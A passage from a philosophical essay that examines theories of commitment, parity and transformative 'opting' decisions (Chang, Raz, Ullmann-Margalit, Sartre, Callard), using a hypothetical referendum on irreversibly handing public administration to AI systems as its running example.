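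Chang answers that given reasons have "first dibs". As long as they favour one option, they determine what a person should do, and a will-based reason cannot reverse the result. The given reasons against the shooting are decisive, so the Mafioso can't make it right by willing it. Similarly, a parent's commitment to satisfy her child's every wish can't make it right to buy a toy that would harm the child.

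The scores used earlier show that this is a rule of priority. In the original example, self-government leads by at most 1.4 points at any reasonable weight. Chang doesn't measure reasons in points, but if we do, a will-based reason worth more than 1.4 would put AI administration ahead at every reasonable weight. Once the risk of disaster has lowered AI administration's welfare score to 6, it trails by between 1.4 and 2.6 points, depending on the weight. Adding a will-based reason worth 3 would still put it ahead, but Chang's rule doesn't allow us to add one, because the given reasons already favour self-government.

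The rule can also make a vote hard to rely on. In the worked example, a commitment may decide the matter if the chance of disaster is 7%, but at 8% the given reasons favour self-government, and no commitment, however wholehearted, can make a yes vote right. Nobody can estimate such a risk to within one percentage point, so voters near that boundary could not tell whether their commitment could decide the matter.

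Even where the options really are on a par, Chang's rule permits some strange reasons. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, adapts Chang's example of Jane, who must choose between banking and painting. Suppose Jane puts her will behind the prospect of turning down poor people who apply for loans. Becoming a banker is permissible and her given reasons don't settle the choice, so her commitment to this ugly consideration gives her most reason to become one. A voter could similarly commit to AI administration because it would humiliate the officials who lose their jobs. Schaab thinks morality limits what people can successfully commit to. That would rule out some commitments of this kind, but it requires a different account of commitment.

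Chang accepts one limit on what we can will to be a reason, which is that nobody can make the fact that she is wearing red shoes a reason to donate a kidney. Chang regards this limit as logical, but Schaab doubts that logic could rule out such a commitment. He suspects that she is relying on our prior sense of what red shoes could be a reason for. If he is right, given facts about reasons constrain commitment even when the given reasons do not settle the choice.

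The rule answers the Mafioso objection as far as conduct goes. But Elson points out that it does little for a critic who doubts that people can create any reason, even a harmless one, just by willing it. The rule governs when such reasons may decide a choice, but it doesn't explain how willing could produce them.

### Why would willing create a reason?

Promising seems to create a reason at will, but as Elson says, it does so by changing the facts. If I promise to give you £10, I have a reason to hand it over that I didn't have before, because I have now made a promise. Chang's voter is supposed to change whether a fact counts as a reason, which is a much stronger claim.

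In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang (2020) examines philosophers' usual explanations of promising and similar acts. She defines a normative power as an ability to create reasons by willing them, in a way that makes those reasons "up to us". She argues that the rules of a social practice can't explain such a power. Murderous thieves may have a rule against informing on each other, but the rule alone gives a thief no genuine reason to keep quiet. Likewise, the rules of promising have authority only if something justifies them.

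The justification might come from a true principle, such as that anyone who promises to do something has a reason to do it. Chang agrees that this would explain where the reason comes from, but objects that it would leave nothing distinctive about promising. When a boulder falls on the path, a walker gains a reason to swerve because a principle connects boulders with swerving. If promises work the same way, a person who promises merely triggers a principle, as the boulder did.

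The features that seem to set promising apart also belong to other acts that give us reasons. People decide whether to promise and what to promise, but they also decide whether to punch someone on the nose, which gives them a reason to make amends. Insults work through words, as promises do, and give the speaker a reason to apologise. A punch, like a promise, also opens up new things to have reason to do, such as fetching an ice pack or driving the victim to hospital. Chang finds no freedom in promising that would make the reasons themselves up to us. She reaches the same verdict on explanations that appeal to human interests or to values, and concludes that the explanation must be metaphysical.

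This argument assumes that people have a distinctive power over their reasons. If they do, perhaps no principle can account for it, but someone who doubts the power can accept every later step and conclude that it does not exist. Thomas Scanlon's theory of promising lends some support to that doubt. It holds that people ought to keep promises because nobody could reasonably reject a principle that requires it, and it does not appeal to any special power of the will. A principle might similarly require citizens to respect the result of a fair referendum. They would then have a reason to go along with AI administration, but it would be a given reason triggered by the vote, and it would apply equally to people who had voted no.

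Chang (2013), in *Grounding practical normativity*, uses naming to model how an act of will might itself create a reason. When parents name their baby Winston, their naming him makes it the case that his name is Winston. The naming seems too close to this fact to be its cause. Naming doesn't require a convention either, because a castaway who had grown up alone could name a ball that washed ashore. Chang calls the relation metaphysical creation and suggests that willing a consideration to be a reason could make it one in a similar way. She admits that metaphysicians have not recognised this relation and that she asserts its existence without arguing for it.

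The comparison shows that people can create some facts by declaring them, and the baby's name is the kind of fact we would expect them to be able to stipulate. But a name doesn't count in favour of anything, whereas a reason has to bear on what someone should do, and the doubt was whether stipulation could achieve that. Chang herself relies on this difference when she objects to the vagueness view on the grounds that stipulating that one career is better leaves the choice as open as before. She can reply that committing isn't stipulating, because a person who commits puts herself behind the consideration. That reply describes the act more fully, but it doesn't yet explain how the act creates a reason.

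Chang also has indirect evidence. She imagines someone who has thoroughly investigated careers as a philosopher and as a trapeze artist, and is practically certain that her reasons for choosing between them have run out. It would seem odd for this person to choose as she might between two cans of soup. She keeps deliberating, hoping to find out which career she has most reason to pursue. This seems perfectly rational, yet it would be pointless if there were nothing left to find. Chang's explanation is that the person can still create a reason, so deliberation sometimes ends with a decisive reason that did not exist when it began.

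Elson thinks ordinary motives explain this behaviour. While planning a trip to Texas, he found what appeared to be the best insurance policy but kept searching. He expected to buy that policy, and did. The extra time made him surer that it was the best and reassured him that he wasn't making a costly mistake. People take their time over careers and mortgages for similar reasons, because the stakes are high. Chang might answer that someone who is practically certain doesn't need reassurance. But people are rarely that confident about a career, and they would be even less confident about an irreversible form of government.

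The priority rule limits what people could do with the power to create reasons, and the case that they have this power is suggestive but not conclusive. Hybrid voluntarism is coherent and fits how people talk about committing themselves to a partner or a cause. But it isn't secure enough to justify a constitutional change by itself, especially when a simpler account of the same choices is available.

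### Raz's alternative: choosing without a new reason

Joseph Raz gives the will a different role. As Elson explains, Raz contrasts two accounts of normal human action. In the one he calls rationalism, a person chooses an option because she thinks her reasons support it most strongly, and the will does little more than carry out that judgment. In the one he prefers, which he calls the classical conception, reasons rule out the options that are worse than some alternative, and the person chooses from those that remain, which Raz calls eligible. Elson's example is a town with five takeaways that are better than all the others, though among the five, none is better than another and no two are equally good. Reason rules out the other takeaways, and the customer chooses one of the five.

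Raz needs such cases to be common, because otherwise the classical conception would describe only a few unusual ones. In Elson's reconstruction, Raz argues that only people's desires could settle nearly all of these choices, and that desires don't supply reasons. If so, reasons regularly leave several options open. Elson rejects this. He thinks it is often vague which option is better, in which case something close to rationalism can survive.

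Raz and Chang could agree about everything before the choice, except whether to describe the remaining options as incomparable or on a par. Chang thinks that by committing to parenthood, the woman may acquire most reason to have a child, whereas Raz thinks she simply chooses to have one. On his view, if asked why, she can cite the bond she hopes to form, which was already a good reason before she chose but has never been decisive.

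The woman's commitment in Chang's account is as unguided as the choice that Raz describes, so the arbitrariness remains, even though Chang may seem to have the advantage of removing it. The woman's given reasons did not settle whether to commit to the parent–child bond or to the freedom of a childless life. If she had a decisive reason to commit to the bond, the options would not have been on a par. Her commitment guides her only once she has made it. Chang's account does explain why her later choices should be consistent with one another, since she now has a reason to act on.

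On Raz's view, a majority could permissibly choose AI administration in the referendum if it was an eligible option. Campaigners could then say that the country had made a reasonable choice, but not that the vote had given anyone a new reason to value the result.

### Regret and withdrawal

The theories differ over what happens to the reason when people change their minds. According to Schaab, Chang believes that since people commit at will, they can also uncommit at will. The will-based reason then disappears. If a woman uncommits before conceiving, her two options are on a par again. If she uncommits after the birth, she still has a given reason to look after the child, because the child's existence triggered it.

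Schaab argues that this makes withdrawal too easy, because people must be able to fall short of a genuine standard. Suppose someone who has committed to a career in philosophy one day stops applying for jobs. She may have broken her commitment or ended it, and Schaab can't see how Chang's account would distinguish the two. If colleagues have come to rely on her, she has let them down, but their reliance is a given reason and doesn't show that she violated the commitment itself.

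Schaab proposes that to commit is to hold oneself accountable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, in which Arnold is standing on Bella's foot. Arnold ignoring Bella's demand that he move is clearly different from Bella waiving it. Similarly, someone can neglect a demand she has made of herself without releasing herself from it. On this account, commitments create obligations, and people can fairly reproach themselves for neglecting one even when something more important got in the way. But someone who makes a demand of herself can also waive it, so Schaab would need to say what separates a real release from a convenient excuse.

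Philip Pettit's *On Three Dogmas of Normativity* (2023), a published comment on Chang's lecture, raises nearly the opposite worry. Pettit agrees that people put themselves behind values, but he traces this to their need to rely on one another. To show that others can trust them, they declare what they stand for and accept that their reputation will suffer if they don't live up to it. Over time these declarations build up a self that other people recognise and the person identifies with. She did not set out to build it and can't dismantle it whenever she likes. Since control over something includes being able to give it up, Pettit thinks it is a mistake to call her investment in that self will-based.

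They may both be right about different cases. A decision to learn the harp is easy to drop, but someone who has campaigned for a cause for twenty years may find that she can't stop caring about it by deciding to. Voters who defend AI administration in public for a decade could end up in the same position. Pettit's account suggests that they might be unable to let go of the value, but that this wouldn't show they had created a reason for it on polling day.

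Withdrawal looks simpler on Raz's view. The person never had an additional reason, so she loses none when she changes her mind. If the other option is still open and eligible, she may take it, subject to any obligations she has since acquired and whatever she would now lose by switching. If it has closed, she can regret missing it without having chosen wrongly.

In private life, someone who withdraws a commitment can usually also leave what she committed to, as a philosopher can leave philosophy. But a voter in the referendum who uncommits after the veto has lapsed loses her will-based reason for the arrangement and still lives under it. From then on, only given reasons could support it in her case, such as how well the systems run the hospitals or how much damage trying to remove them would cause. Whether people can also give up the power to commit is a separate problem.

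### How a failed commitment shows

Regret alone is poor evidence that a commitment has failed, because when options are on a par, each usually offers something important that the other lacks. A mother who committed wholeheartedly may still miss the freedom she gave up, and a citizen who voted yes may miss being able to plead with a planning official.

The case is different if she finds out that her given reasons had not run out. Suppose auditors show, three years after the vote, that AI administration had a 20% chance of disaster all along. In the worked example, that means self-government was the better option on polling day, so no commitment could have given anyone most reason to vote yes, even if the voters were entirely sincere. This depends on what was true when they voted, not on how things turned out. If the chance had really been 1%, a disaster would be terrible luck and would not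 show that the options had never been on a par.

Otherwise, the person may never have committed, but only plumped for an option and justified it once she was living with it. Chang attributes to existentialists the view that people always choose unguided, then project reasons onto what they chose, and that those reasons have no authority over them. Chang rejects this as an account of choice in general, but it fairly describes someone who plumps and rationalises. Such a person may be hard to distinguish from one who committed without noticing, since both will explain their choice only later.

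A mother's other decisions are better evidence of commitment than her explanation of why she had a child. If she has committed to the bond with her child, that should matter when someone offers her a job that would keep her away from home all week. She might still take the job, because people do fail their commitments, but as Schaab observes, they tend to reproach themselves for it. A mother who mentions the bond only when friends ask why she had a child, and doesn't think of it when the job offer comes, probably plumped.

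The ten years of the veto would provide similar evidence about the voters. Those who say they put their will behind a public life without favours should be reluctant to ask a politician to block a ruling just because it went against them. If most of them ask anyway, without embarrassment, they probably voted for such a life without committing to it.

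## Tell opting from converting and drifting

On Chang's theory, a voter whose given reasons have run out can create a new one by committing. She must first weigh the given reasons, using only the beliefs and values she holds on polling day, which the result may change. In *Opting* (1984/85), Ullmann-Margalit argues that the usual standard of rational choice cannot fully guide a person in this position. She returned to the subject in *Big Decisions* (2006).

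She compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for subatomic particles or the universe on the largest scale. Decision theory likewise has trouble with both very small decisions and big ones. In very small decisions, people pick, as they do between identical sweets. Strictly speaking, they don't choose, because choosing requires a reason to prefer one option. These decisions are small because the reasons for each option balance, though a great deal can still depend on them. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, recalls an example from an earlier article by Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, in which a treasure lies behind one of two identical-looking doors. It is rational to open either at random.

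The person at the doors knows what she wants and will still want it when a door opens, but an opter faces options that differ enormously and may not keep the values she used to compare them.

### The four marks of opting

Ullmann-Margalit's examples include the biblical Ruth, who followed her mother-in-law to Bethlehem; the Zionist pioneers who went to Palestine in the 1920s to become "New Jews"; and King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne in 1936 for the woman he loved. She offers them tentatively and doesn't analyse them. Working through the abdication shows how demanding her conditions are.

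An opting decision is likely to transform the person's beliefs and values abruptly. Gradual change through many small choices doesn't count, and neither does a change in income or style of life alone. The change must also result from her own choice, which rules out changes caused by an accident or conscription. Edward chose to abdicate, and his way of life certainly changed. It is harder to say whether his values did, since he already loved Wallis Simpson. If he cared about the same things afterwards, he had changed little more than his circumstances.

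The decision is also irrevocable. People can undo much of what they do by apologising or paying compensation, but an opter either cannot go back or would have to sacrifice too much to do so. Edward could not return to the throne because his brother had become king. Ullmann-Margalit adds that going back may not even make sense for someone whose core has changed. Such a person can wish she were her old self again, much as she can wish she were a Rothschild.

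An opter knows what kind of decision she faces. She believes that she has a genuine choice between at least two viable options, and that the choice is irrevocable and will change her at the core. Edward plainly knew that abdicating was momentous, but it is less clear whether he believed he had a viable alternative. In his farewell broadcast he said he had found it impossible to do his duties as king without the support of the woman he loved. Taken literally, this means he saw no viable alternative.

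Finally, an opter's own account of her life has to mention the life she rejected, and she may judge the success of her new life against it. After an ordinary choice, the options a person turned down play no further part in her life, and she can tell her story without them. This mark fits Edward well if he kept measuring his life in exile against the reign he gave up.

Some opters choose between two new lives, like a gifted young person who could become a concert pianist or a mathematician. Ullmann-Margalit writes this as opting (A, B). In opting (Yes, No), the choice is between a new life and continuing the present one. The abdication and the referendum are both decisions of this kind. Choosing no doesn't quite preserve the old life, however, because people remain aware of what they rejected. Had Edward stayed, he would have reigned as a king who had given up Simpson. A country that narrowly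 rejected AI administration might blame that decision whenever hospital queues were long.

### Converting and drifting

A convert knows that his life is about to change fundamentally but doesn't believe he has a choice. Ullmann-Margalit suspects this describes Tolstoy when he went to live as a peasant, and the Apostles when they left their families to follow Jesus. A convert also tends to condemn his old life, whereas an opter may go on respecting the life she turned down.

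Both differences depend on how the person sees the situation, so an observer can't detect them from the act alone. Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, who were born Jewish, became Christians to remove an obstacle to their careers. Ullmann-Margalit thinks that formal conversions like theirs may be ordinary decisions, or sometimes cases of opting. She also regards Pascal's wager, which gives unbelievers a reason to adopt the Catholic faith, as an invitation to opt. The supporters in the referendum case similarly offer people reasons to adopt a value they don't yet hold.

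A drifter knows that she is making decisions but not that any of them is big. She sees only in retrospect that together they set the course of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who describe people becoming locked into a career or a marriage through a series of small steps, without ever deciding on it. She thinks the fictional Effi Briest may have drifted into her brief affair with an officer, while Anna Karenina opted for hers. Ullmann-Margalit's drifter differs from some of Chang's. One of Chang's becomes a parent because all her friends are doing it, and she may know how much is at stake and still let her friends settle the matter.

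Ullmann-Margalit speculates that people find opting hard to face and look for ways to avoid it. They may pretend the decision is ordinary, or dwell on one option until it seems inevitable. A referendum campaign could encourage either. A leaflet that promises faster benefit payments but omits the lapse of the veto encourages voters to drift. A slogan that AI will soon run every country, however people vote, encourages them to feel, as converts do, that they have no choice.

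People who vote yes for either reason haven't faced the decision that supporters say the vote has settled, because the drifters never considered living under systems that nobody can recall and the others never thought about refusing. A ballot question that stated when the veto ends, along with a realistic account of life after a no vote, would give people the information they need to opt, though it couldn't ensure that they used it.

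### Judging a decision by values it will change

One might expect people to be especially rational about their biggest decisions, because so much depends on them. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of evidence that they are in fact more careless about these than about ordinary ones, though she didn't know how conclusive it was. Some people she asked thought that rational calculation was out of place here, and that after some initial fact-finding one should follow one's instincts. Her own argument concerns someone who does try to decide rationally. It runs as follows:

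1. On the usual view, an act is rational if it is the best way to satisfy the person's desires, given beliefs that rest on enough evidence. Both the desires and the beliefs must be consistent.
2. So what is rational for someone depends on her beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls her rationality base.
3. Opting replaces this base with a different one.
4. The opter cannot know in advance what the new base will be.
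5. She can therefore judge her options only from her present base, although she will live with the result, and assess it, from another.

An opter can gather all the relevant facts, make sure her desires are consistent, and take into account how she expects each option to change her. Ullmann-Margalit agrees that nobody can do better than that. But however carefully the opter chooses, the person who looks back on the decision will judge it by different standards.

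Decision theory already has ways to deal with people who change their minds. Ullmann-Margalit mentions Richard Jeffrey's work on how a change in one belief should spread to others. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI systems are unreliable. She puts the risk of a hospital crisis at 50% if they are and 5% if they aren't:

risk of a crisis = 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5%

A disappointing trial then persuades her that the chance of unreliability is 40%:

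risk of a crisis = 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

Her new estimate follows from her old ones and what she has learned from the trial. The structure of her beliefs hasn't changed.

On Ullmann-Margalit's account, opting affects that structure by changing how a person organises her experience, what she notices and treats as evidence, and how she comes to value things at all. The opter doesn't have to adopt new principles of rationality and may go on maximising expected value as before. Ullmann-Margalit compares the change to a gestalt switch, as when someone looking at a drawing of a vase suddenly sees two faces. A voter may now regard a planning refusal without a hearing as an injustice. After years of AI administration, she may see the same refusal as routine and a request for a hearing as an attempt to get special treatment. She couldn't work out from her present beliefs that she will come to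 see it that way.

Ben-Menahem finds two arguments in the 2006 paper. One is a version of the argument above, which she calls a kind of paradox. If the change goes deep enough, it is doubtful whether the old and new values belong to the same person, so it is unclear whose reasons should justify the decision. In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit says she means the identity of a personality, not the personal identity that philosophers usually discuss. The opter may be the same human being throughout and still have two successive personalities. Ullmann-Margalit calls opting "a gamble on one's future self" in a passage that Ben-Menahem quotes.

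The other argument compares a person's deepest norms to the axioms of a deductive system. A mathematician can use axioms to prove theorems but can't prove the axioms within the system. Similarly, on this view, nobody can give moral reasons for being moral, and people must choose their most fundamental principles without appealing to reasons.

Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions without enough reasons, but she rejects the claim that they can't have any. Nobody's beliefs form a deductive system, and there is no method for making all of them explicit. She thinks people can test their norms by their consequences, as scientists test theories. Those who became disillusioned with communism or with life on a kibbutz usually questioned its results first and its foundations later. She also draws on Hili Razinsky's work on ambivalence, according to which people ordinarily doubt some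 of what they believe. A radical change can therefore come from doubts a person already had, without any break in the self.

This is a good reply to the comparison with axioms, but it does less to answer the argument about two sets of values. The disillusioned communists had seen what their ideal led to before they rejected it, whereas voters in the referendum have to decide before seeing what their choice leads to. Even if someone can have good reasons to revise her values, the revision may still be an improvement by only one of the two sets, the old or the new.

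*Big Decisions* illustrates this disagreement with a story. A man hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them, and he didn't want to become like them. Eventually he had a child, became as boring as his friends, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls him Old Person before the change and New Person after. Old Person preferred not to acquire New Person's preferences, but New Person seems to have approved of having them. She responds to the question of whether he opted "right" by asking who is putting the question, and on whose behalf anyone could answer it.

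The man had predicted the change correctly, so step 4 of the argument doesn't apply to him. His case separates two problems that the 1984/85 essay treats as one, ignorance of one's future values and conflict between one's present and future values. A trial of AI administration could reduce the voters' ignorance, but it might not reduce the conflict. Voters in the referendum also know less about the values they would have after a yes than after a no, because a no would leave them with roughly the values they have now. Someone choosing between two new lives may know equally little about both.

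### Can the usual standard survive?

Chang extends her defence of ordinary theories of choice to these cases. She begins with people who limit what their later selves can do. Ulysses has himself bound to the mast before he hears the sirens. Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, a socialist, wants his future wealth to go to the peasants. He expects to become a conservative, so he signs a contract that only his wife can revoke and gets her to agree never to revoke it. In these stories the earlier self seems to be the real one. Chang accepts that this doesn't apply to parenthood, since a childless person is no more real than the parent she would become. She therefore describes several ways to decide that don't depend on finding a real self.

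One approach is for people to follow their present preferences, informed by what they can learn about their future ones. Suppose a woman wants to remain childless because of her career. She talks to parents who once felt the same and looks up how people's attitudes to work change after they have children. If she learns that she might be ecstatic as a parent, she may prefer to take the risk. If she learns that she might be miserable but deceive herself about it, she may become more determined not to have a child.

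Ullmann-Margalit's conscientious opter already decides in this way, so the two philosophers disagree less about what she should do than about what doing it achieves. The method gives her present preferences the authority to decide how much her future ones matter. In the earlier example, AI administration loses by 4 points on the voters' present values and wins by 5 on their later values. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a point is worth the same on both scales, and let *p* be the weight that voters now give to their later values:

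advantage of a yes vote = 5*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 4

They should vote yes if *p* is above about 0.44 and no if it is below. Chang doesn't propose this formula, but she says that the weight people give to their future preferences will depend on their present ones. A voter who doesn't care about her later self's outlook sets *p* at 0 and votes no, while one who defers to it entirely sets *p* at 1 and votes yes, even though both have followed the method.

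A post on Oxford University Press's blog shows why this can be troubling. A Disney World enthusiast can buy a year's pass that only becomes valid when he turns 80. If he considers only his present values, he will pay a lot for it, even though he expects to care little for the place by then. Chang's method allows him to take that expectation into account but doesn't require him to. The method's best defence is that someone has to decide now, and only the present self is there to do it. That is a good reason to let the present self decide, but it doesn't show that the later self would be wrong to object.

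Chang also suggests a "master" ranking of preferences, made by an ideal version of the person who knows every relevant fact about her present and future life. This ideal version might rank the preferences she would have as a parent above her current ones, presumably because they are better for her well-being. It would then be rational for her to follow the later preferences even if she now dislikes the idea of having children.

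The opter lacks this standpoint. Chang allows that both sets of preferences may be rational, and if they are, knowing more facts doesn't by itself show which to prefer. The ideal self also needs a standard of value, and Old Person and New Person disagree partly about which standard to use. A master ranking would reduce the problem to calculation. In *Difficult Choices*, Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues that rational choice theory implies every choice is like this, because if the aim is to maximise some value, the only possible difficulty is working out the answer. She offers big decisions as one of the cases that challenge this view.

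Sunstein (2023), in *Deciding to Opt*, suggests a standard that the ideal self could use. He agrees that opting raises serious problems for decision theory because preferences and values don't stay fixed. His solution is to ask which choice would make people's lives better, rather than which would satisfy their preferences. The answer depends on what welfare is, and he considers pleasure, a sense of purpose, and "psychological richness" relevant. Psychological richness comes from varied experiences, including ones that change a person's values.

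The proposal would improve the debate about the referendum because supporters would have to show that AI administration would make people's lives go better, not just predict that people will come to like it. Faster services might spare people some misery, but losing any part in government might deprive some of a purpose. Richness is harder to judge because moving to an unfamiliar form of government would be a new experience, but a form that nobody can ever change might offer fewer new experiences later.

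Sunstein's question is better, but voters still have to decide how much each component of welfare matters. A person who values public life may give purpose the most weight now and pleasure the most after ten years of efficient administration. If one option is better on every reasonable weighting, welfare supplies a given reason that settles the choice without commitment. Otherwise the old and new values still conflict, now over how to weigh the components of welfare.

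Chang's last suggestion is to wait, or to break the decision into smaller ones. She acknowledges in a note that Ullmann-Margalit had already recommended small steps. In *Opting*, a woman unsure about marrying a man arranges to live with him first, and an academic offered a chair in a country he has never visited asks to teach there for a term, and then perhaps for a year with his family. The aim is to remove two marks of opting, the abrupt change and the point of no return. Ullmann-Margalit considers this reasonable where it is possible, though some decisions, such as having a child, don't allow a trial period.

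By the time the academic accepts the chair, she says, he probably won't see it as opting any more. That may be because he now knows the place and can decide in the ordinary way. But drifters also don't see their decisions as big ones, so small steps can turn into drifting. To avoid this, people need to know from the start where the steps may lead and really be able to reverse each one.

The referendum's ten-year veto resembles the strategy but omits its most important part, a further decision before the irreversible step. People would get used to the new arrangement gradually, and then that step would happen automatically. A proposal built on small steps might begin with housing benefit alone and require a new vote before each extension, with the old system returning if people voted no. Like any trial, this would still leave out the final step of giving up the veto for good. And by the last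 vote, the earlier steps might already have given voters new values. Small steps give people better evidence and more chances to stop, but they don't settle whose values should count.

Chang's replies show that opters aren't helpless, because they can use their informed preferences and often proceed gradually. But the replies don't show that any choice is best from both the old standpoint and the new one, which is the gap Ullmann-Margalit identified.

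### Is opting an arbitrary leap?

Chang writes that, for Ullmann-Margalit, the agent can only take "a leap of faith", which she explains as opting arbitrarily for one option over the other. If this were correct, opting would closely resemble plumping.

Ullmann-Margalit's later work gives this reading some support. Ben-Menahem quotes her as saying that people choose their canons of morality, logic and rationality "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". She and Morgenbesser had already suggested in their article that picking may underlie what makes us who we are, in which case the smallest and biggest decisions would have something in common.

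In *Opting*, however, Ullmann-Margalit expects opters to be guided by reasons, and uses this to distinguish them from converts, who are usually moved by causes and psychological motives. She also separates three senses of "rational": optimal, merely reasonable, and at least not mad. She denies only that the usual notion of an optimal choice applies to opting. She leaves open whether people can opt reasonably, and recommends small steps to those who want to try. The passage about total freedom concerns a person's most basic canons, which an opter may keep unchanged, according to the earlier essay.

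Opting also isn't arbitrary just because it's a gamble, since people can study the odds before gambling and refuse a bad bet. An opter's reasons don't have to be evenly balanced, either. The man who feared becoming boring had reasons, given his present values, not to have a child, whereas a plumper has no decisive reason for either option. Chang's reading is therefore too strong, although Ullmann-Margalit invites it by saying so little about what makes opting reasonable when small steps aren't available.

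Calling the referendum a case of opting therefore doesn't excuse voters from weighing the risk of disaster or looking for a safer version of the proposal. Supporters also can't infer parity from the fact that the choice would transform people, because one option may be clearly better on the voters' present values.

### Personal and official decisions

Ullmann-Margalit limits her theory to personal decisions. She excludes decisions that people make in an official role and that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war or a judge's decision to pass a death sentence. According to Ben-Menahem, the 2006 paper keeps this limit. Edward's abdication is a borderline case, because he was deciding about his own life but also gave the country a different king.

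The limit excludes the prime minister who puts AI administration on the ballot, but the voters are harder to classify. They hold no office and the result will change their own lives, yet each is also voting on the lives of 99 other people. The theory can describe how hard it is for a voter to judge a life that may change her values, but it wasn't designed to determine how far she may impose that life on others.

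Her part in the change also matters, because an opter transforms herself by her own choice. If a yes needs 51 of the 100 votes, her vote decides whether the country adopts AI administration only when exactly 50 of the other 99 people vote yes. For someone who votes no and loses, the new arrangement is more like conscription than like Edward's abdication. Strictly, then, the referendum is a case of opting only if the country itself can be the chooser, and Ullmann-Margalit's account, which is about individuals, doesn't establish that it can.

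A footnote in *Big Decisions* does mention institutions. Marriage is rare in any one life but common in a society, so an institution can look at such decisions from the outside. It can offer incentives to choose one option over another, for example legal aid work over corporate law. Such an institution influences the big decisions that many people make separately, but it doesn't opt on their behalf or transform itself.

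A government could take this perspective on the referendum. It might require a trial or a waiting period so that voters understand what they are deciding, or it might use its influence to make a yes vote more likely. Ullmann-Margalit covers both possibilities in the footnote but doesn't say when such influence is legitimate.

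## Ask whether people can make themselves value the result

The supporters in the referendum case promise that a people who vote yes will come to value life under AI administration. Three claims are easily run together in this promise:

- By deciding, people give themselves a reason to value the new life.
- Deciding causes them to value it.
- If they come to value it, that shows they decided rightly.

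Any of these can be true while the others are false. A man who decides to take up opera may have good reasons to love it and still be bored at every performance. A gambler may come to love poker because he decided to learn it, even though the decision was bad and ruined his family.

Valuing something also takes more than having a reason in its favour. *Choosing to be changed*, a paper about how to decide on experiences that alter a person, describes valuing as seeing a thing as valuable and so wanting to treat it that way. Someone who claims to value friendship but never helps his friends is either badly confused about friendship or lying. Even if Chang is right that a voter can acquire a will-based reason on polling day, the voter can't acquire the habit of noticing and minding threats to the new way of life that same day.

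### Sartre's student

Broome's example of the student in occupied France comes from Sartre's (1946) lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. Sartre used it to argue that nothing outside a person can tell him what to value. The student's father leaned towards collaborating with the Germans, who had killed the student's brother in 1940, and his mother lived only for him. Staying would certainly help her, but if he left to join the people fighting for his country, he might help nobody, because he could get stuck in a Spanish camp on the way or end up filling in forms in an office. Neither the Christian command to love his neighbour nor Kant's rule against treating people merely as means settled the choice. His neighbour could be his mother or the people fighting, and whichever side he helped, he risked using the other.

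The student proposed to follow his strongest feeling. Sartre replied that the student could measure his love for his mother only by what he did for her. Staying would show that he loved her enough to stay, but he would be arguing in a circle if he then gave this love as his reason for staying. Sartre's advice was "You are free, therefore choose, that is to say, invent." He says the same of military leaders, who realise when they order one attack instead of another that the option "has value only because it is chosen".

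This is the most extreme form of the claim that deciding creates reasons, since it allows no given reasons at all. The philosopher Charles Taylor objected to it in an essay first published in 1976 and later revised as "What is Human Agency?", according to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. Taylor argued that if the student's own choices had created the claims on him, he could end his dilemma by declaring that one of them no longer applied. He could also give himself an equally painful dilemma about whether to go out for an ice cream. He can do neither. His situation is painful because his mother's need and his country's occupation matter whatever he decides.

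In *Existentialist Voluntarism as a Source of Normativity*, Cohen (2008) defends a smaller role for radical choice, a free choice that ultimately rests on nothing. He agrees that the student did not choose the two claims, and that this is why the student has a dilemma. But he thinks that if the reasons on each side are equally compelling, the student can still resolve the dilemma by rejecting one of them. In Cohen's view, people spend most of their lives guided by aims they already have and make radical choices only occasionally.

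Cohen also argues that opting for something gives it some value for the person who opts. People are happy when something they do on purpose works, and embarrassed or ashamed when it doesn't. But if Cohen puts on one brown sock and one black one, he can laugh about it, because he never intended anything about the colours. This is a fair observation, but it gives the supporters little help, because a voter who is ashamed of having voted yes cares very much about her decision without having any reason to value AI administration.

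Chang concedes most of what Taylor wants by limiting what willing can do. In her theory, the needs of the student's mother and of his country both count as given reasons, so he can't will either away. Even if these reasons don't settle the choice and he puts his will behind his mother's need, his country's claim is as strong as before. Taylor's objection is therefore a bigger problem for Sartre than for Chang.

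Part of Taylor's objection still applies to Chang, because on her account no reason guides the moment of commitment. Taylor thinks that someone in the student's position should try to put into words what already matters most to him. He may do this well or badly, and the attempt may change what he cares about, but he is trying to get something right. On Chang's account, once the given reasons have run out, he has nothing to get right until he commits.

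In the referendum, then, voters can't make self-government worthless by voting against it. A yes vote could at most add a reason in favor of AI administration. If voters lose their say over taxes and planning, they lose something of value, even if they have sincerely committed to living without it.

### Learning to value something

People usually come to value new things slowly. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers a student in a music appreciation class who doesn't yet love classical music and may have to bribe herself with chocolate to sit through a symphony. She isn't there only for the chocolate or the course credit, but she barely hears what is good about the music yet, so she can't give that as her reason either. Callard calls her reason "proleptic", meaning that it stands in for a better reason she hopes to have later. The student acts on a grasp of the music's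 value that she knows is incomplete, and it improves as she listens and her teacher points out what she has missed.

Callard calls this process aspiration and contrasts it with ambition. An ambitious person already understands what he wants, such as money, and only needs to get it. Voters who support AI administration because they want shorter hospital queues are ambitious in this sense. To aspire, they would have to try to appreciate something about the new life that they can't yet fully see.

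Callard objects to theories that treat such a change as a single decision, including those of Ullmann-Margalit and Paul. In these theories, an old self has to judge a new self's values from the outside. In her view, a person may have started learning what is good about parenthood long before deciding to have a child, and goes on learning long after the birth. The decision can be an important step in that learning, but it doesn't replace it.

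Deciding to adopt a value raises a further problem. Suppose a voter decides to make herself value life under AI administration. If her existing values support this, she is only working out what they require, not creating a new basic value. If they don't, her choice is arbitrary. Callard answers that an aspirant looks up to her future self instead of designing it and then approving the design. That future self will understand the value better, and the aspirant treats her own present understanding as falling short.

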